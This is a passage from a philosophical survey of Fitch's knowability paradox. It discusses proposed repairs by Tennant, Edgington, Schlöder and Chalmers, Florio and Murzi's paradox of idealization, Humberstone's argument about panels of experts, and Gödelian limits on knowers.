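| 1 | p ∧ ¬Kp | p is true, and nobody ever knows it. | Assumption |
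| 2 | ◊Kp | Somebody could know that p. | Tennant's principle, applied to p |
| 3 | ◊KKp | Somebody could know that somebody knows that p. | From 2, by the KK principle |
| 4 | Kp | Somebody knows that p. | Only truths are knowable, applied to Kp |
| 5 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Somebody knows that p, and nobody ever knows that p. | From 1 and 4 |

Neither p nor Kp is a Fitch conjunction, and people can consistently know either one, so Tennant's original restriction doesn't help. Many philosophers reject the KK principle, since a child can know that it is raining without having any thoughts about knowledge. But an anti-realist may want the principle for a reflective idealized reasoner, and according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Brogaard and Salerno have other derivations that don't use it. Some of these use the rule that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which caused trouble for Restall.

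Line 4 is the weakest step. Caesar's servant could have counted the hairs, and then he would have known that somebody knew the number. His counting would only have revealed that the number was even, but it would have made it true that somebody knew the number. So we can accept that people can discover only facts that already hold, but make an exception for facts about what they have discovered.

Tennant proposed a more general repair in *Revamping the restriction strategy*. He applies the test for contradictions to the assumptions that a statement depends on, instead of to the statement itself, and he restricts the rule behind line 4 in a similar way. This seems to stop the derivation at line 2, because p depends there on the Fitch conjunction at line 1. But we can then no longer assume that p is an unknown truth and conclude that somebody could have known p, which is what the anti-realist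 wanted to say about Caesar's hairs.

Stephenson thinks each new restriction makes Tennant's strategy look less principled, so he proposes to exempt every statement about knowledge. He has to exempt statements about belief too. If knowledge requires belief, nobody could know "p, and nobody ever believes that p", so a principle that covered this statement would imply that every ordinary truth is believed by somebody. The restricted principle still covers the statements about the city and about Jones, so the anti-realist keeps her argument against classical logic. Stephenson justifies the exemption with an idea from Kant, that we acquire the concept of knowledge by exercising our own ability to know things but apply it to other people on a different basis. So we can understand a claim about what others know even if we could never check it.

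This blocks all the derivations about pottery, coins and knowing that one knows. It also blocks the argument about the sun's mass as it stands, since D includes the claim that nobody ever knows anything. But we could replace D with "The sun is the only thing that ever exists, and its mass is x kilograms", which doesn't mention knowledge and would be false in any situation that contained a separate knower. Stephenson would then have to exempt α, perhaps on the grounds that "everything that is actually true" includes truths about knowledge.

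### Truths that learning makes false

In *What One May Come to Know*, the logician Johan van Benthem asks what happens when someone learns a statement. For him, the simplest way to learn is from a true public announcement, which rules out every situation in which the announced statement was false. Suppose Ann can't tell whether Caesar had an even or an odd number of hairs. In fact the number was even, and a reliable source tells her, "It was even, and you don't know that it was."

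Before the announcement, Ann has to consider the first two situations in the table below. The announced statement is true only in the first of these, so she can then rule out the second. The number is even in the first situation, so she now knows that it is even, as the third column shows.

| | Even, before she learns | Odd, before she learns | Even, after she learns | Odd, after she learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
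| The number is even | true | false | true | false |
| Ann knows that it is even | false | false | true | false |
| It is even, and Ann doesn't know that it is | true | false | false | false |
| Either it is even and Ann doesn't know that it is, or Ann knows that it is odd | true | false | false | true |

The announcement was true when the source made it, and it became false because Ann believed it. The same thing happens in quite ordinary cases. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and both children truthfully say, "I don't know whether I am." Each can now work out that she is muddy, because if she had been clean, the other child would have known at once. So both children's statements become false as soon as they hear them.

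Van Benthem uses the last row of the table to show that Tennant's test is too generous if we care about what people can learn. The statement in that row is Cartesian because Ann could consistently know it. If the number of Caesar's hairs were odd and Ann knew that, as in the fourth column, she would know that the statement was true. But the number is actually even. The statement is true before she learns anything, and the only thing she can learn about the number, that it is even, would make the statement false. So she can't learn this truth.

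Similarly, the statements about the pottery are both true only because nobody ever finds the fragment. If an archaeologist found it, at least one would be false, whichever way the coin had landed. This suggests that the anti-realist should exempt truths that the relevant inquiry would make false, even when people could consistently know them in some other situation.

Whether a truth remains true after someone learns it can depend on who learns it. Bob can learn that the number was even and that Ann doesn't know it, and this stays true as long as he doesn't tell her. But it can't become common knowledge between them, which would require both to know it, both to know that they both know it, and so on.

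The original Fitch conjunction is different, because "nobody ever knows it" also covers the time after the announcement. If Ann learns from the announcement that the number was even, then "nobody ever knows it" was false all along. So nobody could truthfully teach her that conjunction. Van Benthem regards the failure of the knowability principle as a reason to study what happens to different statements when people learn them, and he doesn't try to rescue the principle.

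Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Iliev (2012), in *Everything is Knowable*, use the same approach to defend a weaker claim. They count a statement as knowable if somebody would know it after some announcement, and in that sense some truths are not knowable. But for every statement, there is an announcement after which one can know *whether* it is true:

◊(Kp ∨ K¬p)

Here ◊ means "after some true announcement". If the statement is "The number is even, and Ann doesn't know that it is", telling Ann that the number is even is enough for her to know that the whole statement is now false.

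So she learns whether the statement is true after the announcement, which may differ from whether it was true before. In this example she can remember her earlier ignorance and conclude, "It was even, and until now I didn't know that it was." But that is a different truth, about an earlier time, much as somebody in one possible situation might know something about another. The result also assumes that any true statement can be announced. That assumption is reasonable for finding out which truths stay true once learned, but the result can't show that anyone could learn the truth about Caesar's hairs, because nobody who could make the announcement knows what to say.

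## Knowing about the actual world from a different situation

Ann can know both that the number of Caesar's hairs was even and that she once didn't know this, because her ignorance was at an earlier time. In 1985 the philosopher Dorothy Edgington made a similar argument about possible situations instead of times. Nobody in our situation can know the Fitch conjunction about Caesar's hairs, but perhaps somebody in a different situation could know that it is true in ours.

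### Edgington's principle

People often know things about situations they aren't in. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may know that you would be in pain if somebody pulled your tooth, although nobody is pulling it. Edgington suggests that people in other possible situations could likewise know things about ours.

The actuality operator, @, lets us state this. @p means that p is true in our situation, and it still refers to our situation when we consider other ones. Edgington's version of the knowability principle is that if p is true, somebody could know that p is actually true:

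p → ◊K@p

This also removes a looseness in the original principle, which could count a man with one sister as able to know that he has two. If p is actually false, @p is false in every situation, so nobody can know it.

We can add @ to the model with two situations, taking the left-hand one as ours.

| | Nobody counts (ours) | A servant counts |
|---|---|---|
| p (the number is even) | true | true |
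| Kp | false | true |
| p ∧ ¬Kp | true | false |
| K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | false | false |
| @(p ∧ ¬Kp) | true | true |
| K@(p ∧ ¬Kp) | false | true |

The last entry on the right assumes that the servant knows about our situation. If he does, he knows that in our situation the number was even and nobody ever knew it. The steps that led to a contradiction in the original proof no longer do so:

| Original proof | With @ |
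|---|---|
| K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | K@(p ∧ ¬Kp) |
| Kp ∧ K¬Kp | K@p ∧ K@¬Kp |
| Kp ∧ ¬Kp | K@p ∧ @¬Kp |

The last line on the right means that somebody in the servant's situation knows both that the number was even in ours and that nobody in ours ever knows it. The knowledge and the ignorance belong to different people, so Edgington doesn't have to exempt Fitch conjunctions or change the logic. But she does need people in other situations to have this knowledge, since nobody in ours could have it.

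She speaks of situations rather than whole possible worlds because a situation can leave irrelevant matters open. Someone watching a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it, without knowing anything about the weather in Peru. If the servant had to know about our entire world, he would need to know infinitely many details.

### Williamson's objections

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Timothy Williamson's first objection is that Edgington's principle covers too little. Suppose Caesar had an even number of hairs, and let p be the claim that he did. In a situation where he had one more hair, p is false, but @p ("actually p") is still true because it is about our situation. So @p is necessary if it is true at all, and Edgington's principle implies only that people could know certain necessary truths. Anti-realists wanted to say that people could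 know contingent truths too.

Edgington's defenders can answer that someone who knows @p has found out whether Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs in our situation, which is most of what we wanted from knowing p. Whether this answer works depends on whether they can meet Williamson's other objection, that a merely possible person seems to have no way of thinking about our situation in particular.

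The word "actually" refers to the situation the speaker is in, so when the servant says it, he refers to his own situation and not to ours. He also can't point to our situation or receive any information from it. We can't single out his situation either, since countless possible situations contain a servant who counts Caesar's hairs, but we only need to say that there is at least one. The servant, however, is supposed to know something about our situation in particular, so he needs a way to single it out.

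He could try to describe our situation and know a statement of the form "If things were like this, the number would be even". If the description leaves out too much, it also fits situations in which the number is odd, and the statement is false. If it includes the fact that the number is even, he can know the statement without counting anything. Williamson argued that the same problem arises even when the description doesn't mention the number. If the description is detailed enough to always pick out our situation, the statement is true in every possible situation. *Counterfactual knowability revisited* (Schlöder 2019) quotes Williamson's conclusion that knowing it "requires no more than knowledge of a trivial logical truth".

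The last step doesn't follow if some necessary truths are hard to discover. Many philosophers think gold couldn't have had a different atomic number, but chemists still had to find out that it is 79. The step does follow in the standard formal model of knowledge, in which a person knows whatever is true in every situation she can't rule out. In this model everybody knows every necessary truth, including @p for every truth p.

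Wlodek Rabinowicz and Krister Segerberg changed the model so that a person can be unsure which situation is the actual one. This stops @p from being trivial, but Heylen found a new difficulty, which Schlöder explains. Somebody in another situation can know @p only if she has settled which situation is the actual one. In the model, everything true in our situation is then actually true in every situation she can't rule out, so she knows all of it. So if somebody could know one actual truth this way, somebody could know all of them together.

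### Histories that branch

Edgington (2010), in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, replied that possible people can know non-trivial things about our situation. According to Schlöder, she thought philosophers had exaggerated how isolated possible situations are. Some of them share our history up to a certain point, and people there can refer to our situation through the event at which the histories diverged.

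Her example is a comet that is about to disintegrate. Scientists have one chance to land a probe on it and find out what it is made of. In our situation the probe breaks, and nobody ever finds out. In another situation with the same history up to the landing, the probe works, and the scientists learn what the comet is made of. They also know that if the probe had broken, the comet would have been made of the same material and nobody would ever have known.

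Fara and Schlöder point out that an event can have more than two outcomes. If someone rolls two dice, there are 36, and "the other outcome" doesn't pick out any of them. This doesn't matter for the comet's composition, because the scientists know that it would have been the same however the probe had broken. But suppose a faulty bolt broke our probe, and nobody ever knows which bolt it was. The scientists whose probe landed safely can't know which bolt would have broken. Edgington would need a later branch, perhaps one in which the probe breaks in the same way but a camera records it. So different truths need different branches, and some truths may have none, such as truths about a region from which no signal could reach anybody. Williamson had already argued in *On knowledge of the unknowable* (1987) that her treatment of one case doesn't extend to all the cases it needs to cover.

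Schlöder keeps the example of the comet but drops the word "actually". On his view, an unknown truth p is knowable if there is an inquiry that nobody successfully carries out, and anyone who had carried it out would have known that p would be true if nobody had. Let S mean that somebody successfully carries out the inquiry, and let A □→ B mean that if A were the case, B would be. The condition is then:

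S □→ K(¬S □→ p)

If the servant had counted, he would have known that, had he not counted, the number would still have been even. If he also knew that nobody else was going to count, he would have known that, without his count, nobody would ever have known the number was even. So he would have known that the Fitch conjunction would have been true if he hadn't counted.

The condition also covers some truths that an investigation makes false. Suppose a sealed container holds either hydrogen or helium, and the only way to find out which is to open it and let the gas escape. Nobody can learn that the container *holds* hydrogen. But someone who opens it and sets fire to the escaping gas learns that the container would still hold hydrogen if she had left it shut.

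Knowing that the number would be even if nobody counted isn't trivial, because this is false in situations where nobody counts and the number is odd. It also doesn't require knowing everything else about our situation, so Heylen's difficulty doesn't arise. Schlöder has to add a clause for the truth that nobody counts, because everyone knows that if nobody had counted, nobody would have counted. He requires that some other inquiry reveal that nobody counts.

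The weak point is Schlöder's assumption that if the servant's situation is the closest one to ours in which somebody counts, then ours is the closest one to the servant's in which nobody counts. If this assumption is false, the servant may be thinking about some third situation when he thinks about what would have happened if he hadn't counted.

This can easily happen. Suppose the servant didn't count because a fever had left him unconscious. If he had counted, he would have been well, and he would have known that he would still have been well if he had decided not to count. The condition above then makes "the servant was well that day" knowable, although it is false. To avoid this, the servant would have to know *how* he came not to count in our situation, which again requires him to single out our situation.

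Schlöder doesn't believe that every truth is knowable, even in his sense. He claims only that an anti-realist can consistently say that every truth is knowable, and that his definition gives the right answer for ordinary facts, such as the number of oats in the muesli he ate for breakfast.

Other philosophers no longer explain "knowable" as "possibly known". Fara, for example, takes it to express a capacity to know. Someone who can count has the capacity to know how many oats are in his bowl, even if he eats them without counting. If every truth is knowable in this sense, people must also have the capacity to know Fitch conjunctions, even though it is impossible for anyone to know one. It is debatable whether that would be a capacity to know the whole conjunction or only a capacity to know each half.

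According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, André Fuhrmann treats knowability as a single notion that doesn't break down into possibility and knowledge. On this view, a truth can be knowable without anyone in another situation knowing anything about ours. But Heylen argues that Fuhrmann's notion, like Edgington's, leads to possible knowledge of all actual truths.

### Whether "actually" makes the principle trivial

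Goodsell and colleagues think Edgington's original principle is true, but only because it says so little. They use a definition of @ from the logician David Kaplan, on which @ turns every true proposition into the same tautology, written ⊤, and every false one into the same contradiction. A tautology is a statement like "If it is raining, it is raining". If Caesar had an even number of hairs, then "actually, Caesar had an even number of hairs" is simply ⊤, and the principle becomes:

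p → ◊K⊤

This means that if p is true, somebody could know a tautology. Realists can agree.

On this definition, Williamson's worry about singling out our situation disappears, because you can grasp the proposition a function produces without thinking of the function. Some obscure function might turn "Caesar had an even number of hairs" into "grass is green", which children know without having heard of the function. Similarly, the servant can know @p without thinking about our situation, but then he hasn't learned anything about it.

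Intensionalism holds that propositions true in the same situations are identical. If it is right, Edgington cannot mean something else by "actually". On any reading that makes @p necessary when it is true, a true @p is true in every situation, as ⊤ is, so @p and ⊤ are the same proposition.

A finer account of propositions allows a better reading. Propositions might be structured, so that @p is about our particular situation in the way that "Caesar was bald" is about a particular man. Someone who knew only logic wouldn't know @p, read this way. The example of the class of 28 children gave an independent reason for such an account. But to grasp the structured proposition, the servant must be able to think about our situation, so Williamson's question about how he could do that arises again. Schlöder's conditionals also avoid the charge of triviality, because they are contingent and so even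 an intensionalist can distinguish them from tautologies.

### Deriving truths from a description

Chalmers points out that his scrutability thesis is close to one way of developing Edgington's idea. A reasoner could be given a complete enough description of our world and work out what follows, even if she is in a different world. The description, rather than a shared history, would single out our world.

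Chalmers distinguishes several versions of the thesis. On the inferential version, an ideal reasoner who *knew* the basic truths about our world would be in a position to know all the others. This version fails for a reason like Fitch's. Our world presumably contains no such reasoner, and no such reasoner could know this truth. On the a priori version, which Chalmers prefers, the reasoner only has to know that *if* the basic truths hold, the others do too, and she needs no evidence beyond the description.

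Chalmers proposes a description with four parts, which he abbreviates as PQTI. The first part includes facts about large objects as well as particles, as he explains in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*.

| Part | What it contains | A truth that might not follow without it |
|---|---|---|
| P (physics) | all physical truths, for the whole of space and time | Caesar had an even number of hairs. |
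| Q (qualia) | what every conscious experience is like | Seeing red is like this. |
| T (that's all) | a statement that there is nothing more than the rest requires | There are no ghosts. |
| I (indexicals) | who the reasoner is and what time it is | It is now March. |

Chalmers counts the description's vocabulary in families of expressions, such as those of physics or those for experiences. He says that fewer than ten families would be ideal and that more than a hundred would be "pushing things". In the spirit of the thesis, words like "Caesar" and "hair" shouldn't appear, so the reasoner has to work out which collection of particles was Caesar. These limits make the thesis interesting, because every truth would trivially follow from a description that listed them all.

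The description may need further parts. Chalmers argues that moral truths follow from PQTI on every plausible view of morality. Hunt, in *Unscrutable Morality*, objects that Chalmers confuses this claim with the claim that moral truths follow from non-moral truths. If moral truths don't follow from PQTI, we could add basic moral principles to the description. This would preserve the thesis, but the thesis would no longer imply that we can work out what is right from facts about particles and experiences alone.

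The thesis also needs a restriction for vague cases. Suppose Caesar had a barely visible bit of stubble, and it is indeterminate whether it counted as a hair. Even an ideal reasoner could derive neither that his total number of hairs was even nor that it was odd. Chalmers therefore applies the thesis only to determinate truths.

Fitch conjunctions cause no special difficulty. The reasoner can work out from P that the number of Caesar's hairs was even. From the physical facts and facts about people's experiences, she can work out who knew what, if Chalmers is right that such truths follow from the description. She also needs T, because "nobody ever knows that the number was even" is a negative claim, and it would be false if there were somebody whom the description left out. Putting these together, she concludes that if the description is correct, the number was even and nobody ever knew it.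 She may have learned about Caesar's hairs in the process, but this doesn't make the conclusion false, because she isn't one of the people the description is about. (The informed advisers in some theories of value judge our world from outside it in a similar way.)

Even if every truth follows from the description, some truths may be unknowable. To derive every truth this way, we would first have to learn that the description is correct, and nobody could. Missing evidence is one reason, and Chalmers adds another with an argument like Fitch's. Presumably nobody in our world ever believes the full description, and the description includes or implies this fact. If somebody did believe it, she would live in a different world, and her belief would be false.

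Chalmers also considers an attempt to revive the paradox with a new verb. Someone "scries" p if she derives p from the basic truths, and the paradox is supposed to arise for the statement "p is true, and nobody ever scries it". If "the basic truths" means those of our world, someone in another world can scry this statement even though it is false in her world. Scrying is then not factive, so the paradox doesn't arise. If the phrase means the basic truths of the scryer's own world, nobody can scry the statement, but the scrutability thesis doesn't require that anybody can.

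The anti-realist wanted to deny that a truth could be hidden from us forever, but the scrutability thesis allows for such truths. Realists can accept the thesis, and Chalmers himself leans towards the view that truth is correspondence with the facts. The thesis does answer Williamson's question about how a reasoner could single out our world, at least if the description of it is detailed enough, but nobody thereby knows that the world is as described.

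### A proof that nobody could use

Philosophers usually call a statement a priori if somebody could know it without relying on experience. In 2011, Chalmers argued that some statements that look trivially a priori don't meet this definition. He gives a short version of the argument in *The Nonmodal Conception of Propositional Apriority*.

Let q be a proposition that nobody ever thinks of. We can't give an example without thinking of it, but there are surely some, perhaps about the exact arrangement of moss on a remote stone. Let r be the proposition that nobody ever thinks of q. It seems that we could know "r if and only if actually r", or r ↔ @r, just by understanding the word "actually", and that the same is true for any other proposition in place of r.

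| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | @r | In our situation, nobody ever entertains q. | We chose q that way. |
| 2 | □@r | Line 1 is necessary. | "Actually" always refers to our situation. |
| 3 | □(K(r ↔ @r) → (r ↔ @r)) | Necessarily, if somebody knows r ↔ @r, it is true. | Factivity |
| 4 | □(r → ¬K(r ↔ @r)) | Necessarily, if nobody ever entertains q, nobody knows r ↔ @r. | Knowing r ↔ @r involves thinking of q. |
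| 5 | ¬◊K(r ↔ @r) | Nobody could know r ↔ @r. | From 2, 3 and 4 |

Suppose somebody in some possible situation knew r ↔ @r. It would be true there, by line 3. @r would also be true there, by line 2, so r would be true and nobody there would entertain q. But then nobody there would know r ↔ @r, by line 4.

Someone in another situation can think of q and truthfully write "r if and only if actually r". But her "actually" refers to her own situation, so her sentence expresses a different proposition. Chalmers calls such a sentence semantically fragile, because investigating whether it is true changes what it expresses. A Fitch conjunction is fragile in another way, since investigating it changes whether it is true.

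As Goodsell and colleagues note, a simpler version of the argument shows that r itself is an unknowable truth. This version doesn't use distribution, so the anti-realist can't answer it by appealing to Church's fools. But it relies on line 4, which assumes that you can't think of a proposition without thinking of the propositions it is built from.

Goodsell and colleagues show that this assumption has an absurd consequence in Church's logic, where the functions from propositions to propositions include one that turns every proposition into "grass is green". If "grass is green" counts as built from whatever the function was applied to, then it is built from every proposition, and anyone who thinks that grass is green thinks of every proposition. Chalmers could avoid this by holding that propositions are structured and that only their real parts count. The argument would then depend on a disputed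 view of propositions, as several other arguments about the paradox do.

Chalmers has another version for those who think of a proposition as a set of possible situations. He takes r to be true in only two situations, ours and one other, and supposes that nobody knows r ↔ @r in either. As before, r ↔ @r is true only where r is true, so nobody knows it in any situation where it is true. Critics can deny that there are such situations by saying that we already know p ↔ @p for every p, even when we have never thought of p. Chalmers regards this as the main way to escape the argument.

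Chalmers himself responds by redefining "a priori". He proposes that a proposition is a priori if there is a conclusive justification for it that doesn't rest on experience, whether or not anybody could use that justification. The logic of "actually" contains a proof of r ↔ @r, but nobody could use it to gain knowledge, so on this definition r ↔ @r is a priori but unknowable.

The new definition also helps with the scrutability thesis. Suppose no possible being could complete a proof of more than a million steps. A mathematical truth that needed a longer proof would be a priori only on the new definition. The same applies to the derivation of the number of Caesar's hairs from a description of every particle in the universe. Chalmers can therefore defend the thesis even if no possible reasoner could carry out the derivation. An anti-realist can't defend their view in the same way, because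 a proof that nobody could use doesn't make anything knowable.

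## What an idealized reasoner still could not know

Chalmers can appeal to a derivation that nobody could carry out, but anti-realists need someone who could come to know each truth. They usually allow this person to be a better knower than any of us. Which truths count as knowable then depends on how much better the person is and in what respect, although some truths remain unknowable however much the person improves.

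### Degrees of idealization

| Knower | What she has that we lack | What she could find out | What might still defeat her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person like us with more time | years of patience | the result of a very long sum | a proof too complicated for a human memory |
| A finitely better agent | a larger but limited memory, sharper senses | whether that proof is correct | a proof that is longer still |
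| An unlimited computer | the ability to finish any finite calculation | the answer to any question that a finite calculation settles | whether certain calculations ever end |
| Somebody with all the evidence | every observation that anyone could have made | whether Caesar had an even number of hairs | what follows from the observations, if she reasons no better than we do |
| An omniscient being | knowledge of every truth | everything | nothing, if such a being is possible |

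Evidence and reasoning power are different things, so the table is not a ranking. Someone with all the evidence but an ordinary memory couldn't work out next month's weather from the position of every air molecule, and a computer with unlimited power but no information about Caesar couldn't work out anything about his hair.

Strict finitists are anti-realists who allow no idealization. They take "knowable" to mean knowable by agents just like us. Florio and Murzi explain that a statement about very large numbers is then meaningless or false merely because our brains are too small to check it. Dummett argued against this view and applied his point about prime and composite numbers even to calculations with more steps than anyone could take in.

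Most anti-realists agree with Dummett and count a truth as knowable if agents with capacities like ours, or finitely greater ones, could know it. *Intuitionist Truth and the Paradox of Idealization* (2008), a commentary on Florio and Murzi's work, calls this view moderate anti-realism. Realists disagree because they think some truths may lie beyond any finite extension of our capacities. On the moderate view, some finitely better agent could check any given proof, but no single agent has to be able to check them all, and every such agent would find some proofs too long.

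Some limits on a reasoner would remain even with more memory. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, distinguishes computational limits from conceptual ones. Somebody who knows that p may fail to realize that p with 100,000 "not"s in front of it is also true, though a more patient person could work this out by counting them. But somebody who knows that the naked mole-rat is a mammal and has no concept of being cold-blooded can't work out that it is either a mammal or cold-blooded, however long she thinks, until she learns that concept.

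Rossi also observes that a more capable agent can deduce at least as much as a less capable one. But a better reasoner may still be unable to know a truth that a worse one could know. Suppose that nobody is cleverer than the cleverest human. An ordinary person could know this, but a reasoner cleverer than any human could not, because her existence would make it false.

### The paradox of idealization

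Florio and Murzi use a truth of this kind to construct a new argument against the knowability principle. They count an agent as idealized if her perception, memory and other cognitive capacities finitely exceed ours. Besides distribution and factivity, they assume two things:

- There is a truth, q, that only an idealized agent could know.
- There are no idealized agents.

For example, q might be the statement that a certain enormous number is prime, which nobody has a good enough memory to check. In the formulas below, Ix means that x is idealized, and ¬∃xIx means that nobody is idealized.

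| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kₐ(q ∧ ¬∃xIx) | In some possible situation, an agent a knows that q is true and that nobody is idealized. | Assumption, for reductio |
| 2 | Kₐq ∧ Kₐ¬∃xIx | She knows that q, and she knows that nobody is idealized. | Distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | Ia | She is idealized. | Only an idealized agent could know q. |
| 4 | ¬∃xIx | Nobody is idealized. | Factivity, from the right half of 2 |
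| 5 | ¬◊∃xKₓ(q ∧ ¬∃xIx) | Nobody could know that q is true and that nobody is idealized. | 3 and 4 contradict each other. |

By the two assumptions, "q, and there are no idealized agents" is true. Nobody could know this conjunction, so the knowability principle is false. The proof doesn't show that q itself is unknowable, since an idealized agent could know q. But if such an agent existed, the other half of the conjunction would be false.

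The argument works for anything a knower would need but nobody has. Suppose no creature ever sees a certain colour, and only someone who has seen it could know what it looks like. Then nobody could know the truth that it looks a certain way and no creature ever sees it. Florio and Murzi point out that Fitch's paradox is a trivial case of the same argument, in which the thing needed is knowledge of p itself. If nobody knows p, then "p, and nobody knows p" is unknowable.

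Dividing knowledge into levels doesn't remove the contradiction between lines 3 and 4, because that contradiction is about whether an agent is idealized, and neither line mentions knowledge. In Fitch's proof, the division turned the contradiction into the harmless claim that somebody knows₂ that p while nobody knows₁ that p. An anti-realist could divide "idealized" into levels too, but she has no independent reason to. She would also have to do the same for every other word that could take its place, such as "sees" in the colour example.

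Intuitionistic logic doesn't block the proof either. The proof uses reductio only to show that nobody could know something, and intuitionists allow reductio for negative claims like this. An intuitionist who accepts the knowability principle therefore has to reject at least one of the two assumptions about idealized agents.

She might say that an ordinary agent could have known q if the universe had been different. The 2008 commentary gives the example of a distant star that nobody can locate. People with exactly our abilities might have located it with better telescopes, or if starlight had dimmed less over distance. Similarly, a proof that is too long in every actual language might be short in another one.

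Florio and Murzi reply by adding to q a description, s, of our universe's space-time structure or of the languages people actually use. Anyone who knew "q and s" would have to be in a universe like ours in that respect, where q is too hard for ordinary agents. The paradox then arises for "q and s, and there are no idealized agents".

The commentary suggests redefining an idealized agent as one with better capacities, resources or environment than any actual agent. This handles the example of the star, but it also makes the new paradox more like the old one. Under this definition, the servant who counts Caesar's hairs might be idealized merely because he is in the right place and has free time.

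An intuitionist may prefer to say only that not every truth is within our reach, without asserting that there is a truth beyond our reach, just as she didn't assert that there is a truth nobody ever knows. Florio and Murzi answer with a mathematical statement that a finite calculation would settle, but only an idealized agent could complete the calculation. Even an intuitionist accepts that such a statement is either true or false, so either it or its negation is a truth that only an idealized agent could know.

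The commentary derives a contradiction without assuming that the statement in question is true or false. Let q be the statement that there is life on some inaccessible planet, and suppose that only an idealized agent could know q, and likewise for not-q. If there are no idealized agents, the knowability principle implies that q isn't true, because otherwise the paradox would arise for q. By the same reasoning, not-q isn't true either, which is a contradiction. The commentary concludes that this raises no difficulty for intuitionists beyond Fitch's original paradox, since they can deny that both suppositions hold for any given planet, though they would then need another way to acknowledge our limits.

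An anti-realist could reply that idealized agents do exist. If "idealized" means better than any *actual* agent, this is absurd, because an actual idealized agent would have to be better than itself. If it means better than any human, the reply could be true. But anti-realists arrive at the knowability principle by thinking about meaning, and it would be odd if thinking about meaning showed that humans can't be the cleverest creatures in the universe.

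Finding idealized reasoners wouldn't completely solve the problem. Presumably q could still have been true in a universe without them. If the knowability principle is necessary, then relative to that universe, someone could have known both that q was true and that nobody was idealized. The contradiction returns, provided that whatever is possibly possible is possible. An anti-realist could avoid it by saying that her principle is true but not necessary, but Florio and Murzi think this would abandon the idea that truth *cannot* go beyond what people could know.

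They suggest that anti-realists may do better with Tennant's or Edgington's approach. Tennant can exempt the new conjunction only if his test for contradictions takes into account that only an idealized reasoner could know q, since logic alone doesn't prevent anyone from knowing the conjunction. Stephenson's exemption for statements about knowledge and belief doesn't obviously apply to a statement about how good people's memories are. Edgington's approach fits better, because an idealized agent in another situation could know that q is true in ours and that nobody here is idealized, if she had some way of thinking about our situation.

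### Dividing the truths among experts

Humberstone's argument about Ann and Bob shows that a finite panel of experts cannot know everything between them unless one member already knows everything. Fan sets out the argument step by step.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every truth, Ann knows it or Bob knows it. | Assumption |
| 2 | If "p and q" is true, Ann knows "p and q" or Bob knows "p and q". | From 1 |
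| 3 | If Ann knows "p and q", she knows p. | Distribution |
| 4 | If Bob knows "p and q", he knows q. | Distribution |
| 5 | If p and q are both true, Ann knows p or Bob knows q. | From 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Either Ann knows p if it is true, or Bob knows q if it is true. | Classical logic, from 5 |
| 7 | Either Ann knows every truth, or Bob knows every truth. | From 6, since p and q could be any propositions |

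The same argument works for a panel of fifty. If no member knows everything, we can choose one truth that each member doesn't know and combine the fifty truths into a single conjunction. A member who knew this conjunction would know every truth in it, including the one we chose because she didn't know it. So the conjunction is a truth that no member knows.

A panel may not know a truth that it could easily work out. Suppose a geologist knows that a bridge stands on clay, and an engineer knows that the bridge will collapse if it stands on clay. Neither knows that the bridge will collapse, but they could find out without more research by telling each other what they know.

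The result doesn't hold for an infinite panel. Suppose each mathematician in an endless succession checks one more number than the last to see whether it is prime. For any finite collection of these facts, some mathematician knows the whole collection, but none knows all the facts.

Fan also reports a version about false beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob are never both wrong about the same thing, so whatever they both believe is true. If Ann has a false belief p and Bob has a false belief q, then as good reasoners they both believe "p or q", which is false, contrary to the assumption. Agreement between two ideal reasoners can therefore guarantee truth only if at least one of them has no false beliefs. This need not hold for ordinary experts, because they don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

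Humberstone applies the same reasoning to desires. If everything that Ann and Bob both want comes true, then one of them gets everything they want. The argument is less convincing here because it assumes that whoever wants p also wants "p or q". Someone who wants her letter posted doesn't necessarily want it to be either posted or burned.

Fan rejects line 2 of Humberstone's argument because he thinks a conjunction can be too much for a finite mind even when its parts are not. But the argument needs only one truth that Ann doesn't know and one that Bob doesn't know. If Ann doesn't know the capital of Peru and Bob doesn't know the boiling point of methanol, the conjunction of those two truths is short enough for anybody. Fan's objection would succeed only if no truth that Ann doesn't know could be combined with any truth that Bob doesn't know, and it is hard to imagine two people for whom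 this would be so.

### When the evidence is gone

Even with a better memory and a faster mind, a reasoner would need evidence to know whether Caesar had an even number of hairs, but "all the evidence" could mean several things. All the evidence that exists today presumably doesn't settle the question, and neither does all the evidence that anybody has ever had, if nobody counted. To be sure of an answer, she would need all the evidence that somebody *could* have gathered, including what a servant would have seen if he had counted.

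Nobody could gather all of this evidence in a single possible situation, because gathering some of it prevents gathering the rest. For example, nobody can both strike Hand's match and find out how long it would have lasted in a drawer. An idealized reasoner can learn about both only if she receives evidence from situations that exclude each other, as Chalmers's reasoner does when she is given a complete description of the world.

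Lost evidence limits every reasoner in our position, however intelligent. But unlike the paradox of idealization, it doesn't imply that there is a truth nobody could have known.

### What no computer could work out

A reasoner who follows fixed rules can't know everything even in mathematics, which seems a better place for pure reasoning because a mathematician doesn't have to find a witness. Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, describes an ideal knower who starts with some basic truths and knows whatever follows from them. She may have infinitely many basic truths, as long as a computer could list them, and she may know as much biochemistry or physics as we like. She uses only finitely many premises at a time, and she knows at least basic arithmetic.

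In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that such a knower can't derive every truth of arithmetic. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about what she can prove become statements about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement that is true if and only if it doesn't follow from her basic truths. If it did follow, it would be false, but valid rules can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. So the statement doesn't follow from her basic truths, which means it is true and she can't derive it.

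Adding the missing statement to her basic truths doesn't fix this, because the proof then produces another missing statement. Grim explains that adding an infinite series of missing truths doesn't help either, provided a computer could still list them.

Another reasoner may know the missing truth, so it isn't unknowable for everybody. In a lecture in 1951, Gödel considered whether there are questions that no human mind could answer. He concluded that at least one of two things must be true:

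- No machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that human minds could ever prove.
- There are questions of arithmetic that human minds could never answer.

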